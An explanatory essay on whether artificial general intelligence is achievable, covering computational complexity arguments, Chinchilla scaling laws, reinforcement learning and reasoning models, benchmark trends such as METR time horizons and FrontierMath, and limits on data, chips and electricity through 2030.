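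Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees, and he does not claim to have shown that learning it is feasible.

### Training even three units perfectly is hard

Computer scientists have known for decades that training can be intractable in the worst case. Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with three units. Two receive the inputs, and the third receives their outputs. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

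Such a network can compute a XOR b. The first unit outputs 1 if a + b is above 0.5, and the second outputs 1 if a + b is above 1.5. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. These settings are easy to find for two inputs. With n inputs and a long list of examples, deciding whether any settings reproduce every example is NP-complete.

The general training problem is probably harder still. In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, Abrahamsen et al. found that deciding whether some weights bring a network's total error below a given threshold is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists widely expect this to be harder than any problem in NP.

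Engineers train networks successfully anyway, partly because they don't need perfect answers. A network that labels 95% of photographs correctly is useful, and if some of the training labels are wrong, fitting all of them can make the network worse. Engineers can also add units if a network cannot fit the examples, whereas Blum and Rivest's problem fixes the number at three. With one first-layer unit for each example, it is easy to calculate weights that fit every example, though a network built that way may do badly on new ones.

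The remaining reason is that photographs and sentences are not worst cases. To prove that training is NP-complete, a theorist constructs examples that encode some other hard problem, and there is no reason to expect ordinary data to do that. But accepting approximate answers does not make every case easy, since even a program that only has to beat chance fails on Hirahara's hard cases. Nobody has a complete theory of which real problems are easy, either for learning or for SAT solvers.

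### Do hard problems limit AI more than people?

Some critics argue that even a very capable AI would soon reach problems so hard that extra computing power hardly helps. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that an AI can often settle for an approximation, as delivery firms do when they plan routes. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, but good methods find routes within 1% of the shortest, even for millions of cities. Branwen adds that an AI can avoid a hard problem by reaching its goal another way.

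Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. Two programs have the same complexity if their running times grow at the same rate on larger problems, even if one is 1,000 times faster and finishes in a day what takes the other nearly three years. Such a speedup helps much less when the work grows exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the work, a program that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

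Small advantages can also have large effects. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of the rounds in a 1,001-round match. An AI might similarly outcompete people by making slightly better decisions, without solving any computationally infeasible problem.

People face the same mathematical limits. Cognitive scientists generally assume that human abilities must be computable in a realistic time with limited resources, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the tractable cognition thesis. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Complexity no bar to AI* concludes that if complexity ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it. This does not refute van Rooij and colleagues, who accept that running a human-like program may be easy and argue only that finding one is hard.

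The same commenter defends complexity as a rough guide, especially when it measures how hard it is to approximate an answer in the average case. Few proofs about learning establish that difficulty for realistic data, because they would need a mathematical description of the data.

### Are minds too complex to model?

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, restates the argument of an earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their objection does not depend on computing time. They say that people, and the processes that make them intelligent, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer. An AGI would also have to act in environments that are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that averages from past observations need not hold in future. A long record of dice throws is a good guide to the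 next throw, but a conversation may never repeat, and each remark can change what the speakers say next.

Landgrebe and Smith reject two theoretical replies. One appeals to universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The other appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, including a brain. Nobody has proved this claim about physics, so they can consistently deny it.

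Landgrebe and Smith also discount rising test scores because test questions leak into training data, some tests are badly made, and companies optimise their systems for the tests. These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but they do not show that AGI is impossible. Leaked answers cannot explain how AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had proved before.

Critics of the book reply that the failures of today's mathematics show at most that AGI is impractical with current methods. Someone may develop better mathematics, and an AGI may not need a perfect model of a mind. People cope with conversations and other unpredictable situations that they cannot describe with equations. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a brain can cope in some way that no computer could even approximate, and the difficulty of writing down a complete model of the brain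 does not show this.

### Is deep learning a cheap search for short programs?

Some researchers think that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, approximates a search for the shortest program that fits the data, but takes less computation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for a version of this view in a 2023 talk.

Each setting of a network's weights is in effect a program, and training moves from one to another in small steps. The computation needed for each pass through the data grows roughly with the size of the network times the number of examples, whereas trying every possible program takes exponential time. But training is not guaranteed to find a short program, or even a good one.

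A neural network may favour simple rules because many different settings of its weights produce the same simple function. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis tested this on a small network with seven on-off inputs and random weights. There are 2^128 possible functions of these inputs, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice, but simple functions appeared repeatedly. Solomonoff's theory of induction also gives simple explanations more weight, but by an exact rule.

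Language models can also compress data, because a program that predicts well can store the expected parts in fewer bits. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used a model trained mainly on text to compress pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. But the model has 70 billion weights and takes up far more space than the test data. Solomonoff's method would have to count the model as part of the description.

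Other results are evidence against a close match. Researchers at Google and elsewhere showed in 2016 that ordinary image networks can perfectly fit photographs with random labels, even though random labels have no short description. These networks are large enough to memorise their data, so their size does not force them to find a simple rule. Training can also miss a simple rule. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to compute the XOR of an unknown subset of the input bits. With 30 bits the networks did no better than chance, although a computer can find the rule almost instantly by solving linear equations.

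Training fails here because getting a few of the relevant bits right does not reduce the error, so small changes give no sign of progress. If the examples also show the running result after each bit, every step is an XOR of at most two bits, which a network can learn. This supports Guerzhoy's point that including the intermediate steps can make a hard problem easy. Deep learning therefore seems to favour simple rules that it can reach through gradual improvement, but no theorem shows that it comes close to finding the shortest program.

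### Which routes do the arguments limit?

NP-hardness is most serious for the exact route, because a solver that is fast on every problem can exist only if P equals NP. Learning faces the same obstacle only if it has to find the best possible program or work on every kind of data, and scaling requires neither.

The Ingenia Theorem does not apply to brain emulation, which copies a brain's parts instead of learning from its owner's behaviour. Emulation still requires fitting some unknown parameters, as in the model of the fly's visual system, and an exact fit could be intractable in the worst case. Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies more directly to emulation, because an emulation is a model of the system they consider impossible to model. Their argument counts against the learning route only if an AGI has to reproduce a human mind, which most definitions do not require.

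## How does scaling learned systems work, and how far has it come?

Developers of large AI systems now use compute in three ways. They train a model to predict text, give it practice on problems whose answers a program can check, and let it work for longer on each question. Until about 2024, nearly all the extra compute went into training models to predict text.

### Learning by prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A stage of training called pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows more likely. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data and developers can use most of the public internet. The same method works on images, sound and video once software has converted them into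 tokens.

The error measure, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If the model assigned that token a 50% chance, the loss for the token is 0.69, and if it assigned a 1% chance, the loss is 4.6.

Predicting text well can require more than knowing which words go together. Continuing "the capital of Mongolia is" requires knowing a fact, and continuing a long sum requires arithmetic. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict moves. In a later experiment, a model predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map was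 full of impossible routes. A model with a low loss may therefore have either an accurate or a badly distorted picture of the world.

In pretraining, developers increase the number of weights, or parameters (N), and the number of tokens (D). The compute C follows from these:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating the corrections to the weights then takes about twice as many operations.

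### What does a hundredfold increase in compute buy?

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. They recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

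Hoffmann's team summarised its experiments in a scaling law, a fitted formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

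A hundredfold increase in compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| A/N^a | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| B/D^b | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Loss | 1.937 | 1.814 |

The part of the loss that training can remove falls by half, but the total loss falls by only 6%. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gives the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and the formula implies that no model could exceed 18.5%.

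These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots on a chart in the original paper, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. With the refitted constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.886. This is a smaller gain than the published constants predict, because more of the starting loss is unavoidable.

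The correction supported Chinchilla's use of 20 training tokens per parameter. The original formula implied that a model should train on about 70, but the refitted formula gives about 20, as do Hoffmann's two other methods.

This ratio is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run. In most of the tests in *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula extrapolates more accurately than the original. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and notes that simple ones sometimes break down.

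### Why a lower loss does not say which abilities appear

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model improves from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it a 90% chance. It has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045:

ln(0.9 / 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.0045

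That is about 4% of the drop in loss that the published formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could have lowered the loss by the same amount.

Abilities can also appear abruptly even when the underlying skill improves gradually. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

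Chinchilla's results show that a model's loss is only loosely connected to its test scores. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of texts, yet it did worse on four of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its overall score was also hard to predict. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early.

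### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own answers. Developers first used it to make models more agreeable, by having people rate their replies. In mathematics and programming, software can now grade the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against a set of tests.

In a common version, the model attempts each problem 16 times. Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be ones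 it solves only some of the time.

Developers scale reinforcement learning by increasing the number of problems, the number of attempts and the length of each attempt. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its first reasoning model, o1, and o3.

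Khatri's team found that success on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, R_max is its ceiling and C is the compute spent. M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 1, a run using ten times M gets 91% of the gain, and one using a hundred times M gets 99%. Past a certain point, more compute raises R very little unless the developers also change the model, the data or the method.

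The ceiling depends heavily on details such as numerical precision. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at small budgets would have fallen behind at large ones, so researchers can choose the wrong method from a short experiment unless they extrapolate the curve.

The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. This extrapolated by only a factor of two, whereas one of Hoffmann's methods for Chinchilla had extrapolated from experiments to a run nearly 200 times larger. Khatri's test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve forecasts success on similar problems.

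There is little other evidence. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws as compute grows, but notes that few such studies exist. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the accuracy of such forecasts varies with the training data and the subject tested.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

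Cheng and colleagues also investigated whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They compared how often models solved a problem in one attempt with how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, before training, a model might solve one of a test's two problems in 30% of attempts and the other in 0.5%. Given 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average success in one attempt rises from about 15% to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the problems, however often it tries.

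Cheng's team found this pattern in most cases, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Training on mathematics also improved performance in some other subjects and worsened it in others, and two models trained on the same data often changed in opposite directions.

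The team then compared the strategies in the models' written reasoning. After training, one model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new to the model, but 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

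These experiments used models with 12 and 14 billion parameters and 200 training steps, both far below what the largest companies use. They don't show whether much longer training adds abilities or mainly makes rare ones dependable. The difference may matter less for building AGI than it seems, since a method that a model finds once in a thousand attempts is of little use until the model can find it reliably.

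### Working for longer on each question

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, roughly two FLOP per weight. A model of Chinchilla's size therefore uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, whether the question is trivial or an unsolved research problem. It can do more calculation on a question by writing more tokens.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out their working before they answer. The text serves as the transformer's working memory, so the model can store intermediate results, check them and abandon an approach that fails. Intermediate steps help for much the same reason they help a network learn a long XOR. Writing 10,000 tokens of working uses 100 times as much compute as writing 100. Reinforcement learning makes the extra tokens useful by rewarding working that leads to right answers.

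Companies now sell this as a setting. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its November model at a reasoning level called "xhigh" with a competitor's model at its maximum. A system can also make several attempts in parallel, which helps only if something can pick out the best one. Or it can divide a job among many copies of a model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. A thousand subagents working the whole time would add up to about 22 years of running time.

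Better models can also take less time per task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes the best-known historical argument for scaling. Sutton argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. One of his examples was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly through massive search, to the disappointment of researchers who had tried to program the way masters think. He gave similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

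Robotics may be the latest example. Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Fable also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, although Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Fable on some of the robot tasks the model can do. Alex Albert of Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, said that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The RoboDojo score is a company's result in a simulator, and some specialised systems evidently still did better.

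Sutton's argument favours computation over built-in knowledge, but it doesn't single out language models, because he named search as well as learning. Deep Blue's search has more in common with a constraint solver than with ChatGPT. His former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for a company that plans to build AI that learns entirely from its own experience. In Silver's view, language models still depend on human knowledge because they start by imitating human text.

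The lesson also gives no guidance on how to spend the computation. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount but got clearly different results, and researchers had to invent the transformer before they could scale it. Sutton drew his examples from fields where scaling computation had already succeeded, and most of those fields have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. He wrote that progress comes "eventually" but gave no date, so we can't infer from the lesson whether today's methods will reach AGI before the money runs out.

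### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A test stops being useful for tracking progress once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. For each test, it fits a curve relating a model's index value to its expected score, so easy tests can separate weak models and hard tests can separate strong ones. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

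On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives 174 for Fable 5.2 in November. The same chart puts GPT-4 at 122, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. The scores of 167 and 174 may therefore come from different versions of the scale and not be directly comparable. Even within Epoch's September table, Claude Fable 5's 1.4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was small compared with the 90% interval for each model, which was about six points wide.

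Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

An index point has no meaning outside the tests, so a score of 160 does not mean that a model is twice as useful as one that scores 80. The index also measures only what its tests cover, which is mostly short, well-defined problems with answers that are easy to mark. A separate Epoch test uses a complex board game to see whether AI systems improve with practice, and its results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

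### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to show how a system's success rate falls as the human time rises. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The AI itself may take only minutes to finish such a task.

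| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but it later changed its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%.

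METR now calls any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. To estimate a horizon, it needs tasks that a system fails about half the time, and its current collection has too few long ones. Once a system completes most of those, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to write them and also pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

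A system with a two-day horizon would not necessarily be able to replace an employee for two days. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the horizon at 80% is much shorter. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much office work depends on colleagues, unstated preferences and knowledge of what happened last month.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch's FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 contains its hardest, research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

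The two scores come from different versions of the test. The tier began with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43, part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had also paid for much of the benchmark and received many of the problems, though Epoch withheld some. Neither fact comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 98%, especially since AI systems have solved open research problems.

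Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check, so a system can get full marks without a valid proof. The test also leaves out a large part of a mathematician's work, which is deciding which questions to ask and recognising which results matter.

### Is this still scaling?

Learned systems made steady and sometimes accelerating gains on measured tasks through November 2026. The evidence that companies achieved these gains by scaling up a single method is much weaker. From 2020 they mainly enlarged models. After Chinchilla they added training data, and later they trained small models on far more data per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio to make them cheap to run. Since 2024 they have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and in 2026 into large groups of agents.

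Two DeepSeek models give a rough idea of how much a change of method can add to a model's capabilities. The company made its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained network as its ordinary model V3, and released the two less than a month apart. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 on the Capabilities Index and R1 at 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is more than a year's progress for models without reasoning. If R1 needed about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, the gain took only a few per cent more training compute, although R1 also uses more compute per answer.

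Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. Multiplied together, these give:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The team rounds this down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute", which counts more efficient algorithms as if they were extra hardware. At that rate, effective compute grows a hundredfold in two years. Without better algorithms, the same growth would take about three and a half years, so algorithms account for a large part of the growth that people attribute to scale.

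Ilya Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field has returned to research, "just with big computers". The newest results fit his description fairly well. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, though Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Thezvi thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, so higher scores may now matter mainly for difficult work.

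These changes of method make the scaling route harder to refute, because when one kind of training gave diminishing returns, developers found another that used compute better, and they may do so again. The changes also make progress harder to forecast. The law that Hoffmann's team fitted in 2022 could not have predicted the gains from reasoning models, and a curve fitted to today's training runs will not account for whatever method comes next.

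## Can data, chips, power and money keep up with scaling?

By 2024, developers were increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from that year, examined whether they could keep this up. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a model from 2019 that wrote barely coherent text. The study also estimated the largest run that each input would allow. It counted chips in units of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022:

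| Input | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | Does not apply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

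Delays limit scaling because chips have to wait for one another's results, and a larger model has more steps that must run in sequence.

It is hard to tell whether the largest training runs have kept to the trend. The biggest in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of fourfold a year from there gives about 10^27 by November 2026. The largest published estimate is half that, 5 × 10^26, but companies rarely disclose their training compute, so a bigger run may exist. Getting from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 in four years would require growth of about 4.5-fold a year.

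### Has human text run out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, originally predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections do, and in 2024 the team revised its paper to count the whole indexed web. Google's index has about 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

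250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for uncertainty in each number, the team estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can use it several times, so the usable stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. The team therefore expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers kept training small models on extra text.

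On that trend, the largest training sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but the published figures for this year's models are lower. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 trillion for Trinity Large, and Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, gives 32 trillion for DeepSeek V4. From 32 trillion, growth at the same rate would reach 400 trillion in 2029. The leading American companies don't publish their figures and may be closer to the limit.

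Developers can get more out of a fixed supply of text. *q0* (2026) cites a finding that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes, after which its value declines. Too many passes can make a model worse. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that better training settings and averaging the predictions of several models lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with an earlier method. This drop is larger than the published Chinchilla formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. But the experiment used only 100 million tokens, while Chinchilla used 14,000 times as many, so it is weak evidence about the largest models.

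Private messages and social media posts contain perhaps two quadrillion more tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and call such use a grave violation of users' privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

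### Can models write their own training data?

Models can write text far more cheaply than people can, but training on that text risks model collapse. A model's output contains fewer rare facts and unusual styles than the human text it learned from, so if each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, the writing becomes more uniform and less realistic.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic (model-written) text. With plenty of data, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of their training text was web pages rephrased by a model than when they trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text gave no such speedup. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave clearly worse results, and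 mixtures that included these textbooks showed the pattern that model collapse predicts.

The comparison used unfiltered web text, so some of the speedup probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which large developers already remove. The models also had at most 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones tolerated less synthetic text.

Theoretical results are less encouraging. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes earlier work in which even a small share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving as it gets more data. Developers try to control which synthetic text they use. DeepSeek removes automatically generated pages from its web data, according to Kili Technology. The makers of Trinity Large deliberately add synthetic text.

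Synthetic data work best where software can check them, as in mathematics and programming. They also cost compute. Epoch AI considered a new model with N parameters and ten times the training compute of its predecessor, which would have about N/3.2 parameters. Suppose the older model can write text good enough for the new one by doing ten times as much reasoning. Writing takes two FLOP per parameter, so each useful token costs:

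10 × 2 × N/3.2 ≈ 6.3N FLOP

Training on that token takes another 6N FLOP, so synthetic data would roughly double the total compute. Epoch calls this estimate very speculative because nobody had shown that the method works for pretraining at that scale.

Reinforcement learning is another way to turn compute into data, because the model learns from its own attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for mathematics, programming and other areas, then training a single model to imitate them all. Somebody still has to supply the tasks and a way to score them. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it. Real experiments take time, so extra chips would speed up this kind of learning much less than they speed up practice on mathematics problems.

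### Chips and memory

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This falls within the 2024 study's forecast of 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth a year, which assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would become 44% faster each year.

There are enough chips for a much larger training run than any published so far. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 145,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI. The run that Epoch projected for 2030 would need almost 20 million H100s.

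But companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warned that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents that work through very long texts. It predicted that prices for the best models would rise and ordinary users would switch to smaller ones.

In 2024, the main bottlenecks in chip production were making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and packaging it with the processor. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. Memory also limits how many agents can run at once, because each one needs room for the text it is working on. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents using frontier models. Manufacturers can build more factories, but this takes years. Developers can also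 use existing chips more efficiently. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

If the largest training run grows fourfold a year while chip output grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of output has to rise 1.6-fold every year. Longer runs have helped fill the gap, accounting for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Beyond that length, it makes more sense to start later with better chips and algorithms.

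### When would one run use a tenth of America's electricity?

Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s in 2024. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but the study expected chips to be four times as efficient, lower numerical precision to save another factor of two, and the run to last three times as long:

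27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts

The study rounds this to 6 gigawatts. In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs in 2030.

The largest AI data center in operation is Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an earlier Epoch projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. To reach 9 gigawatts by then, the capacity of the largest site would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, which is slower than the recent growth in power for frontier training.

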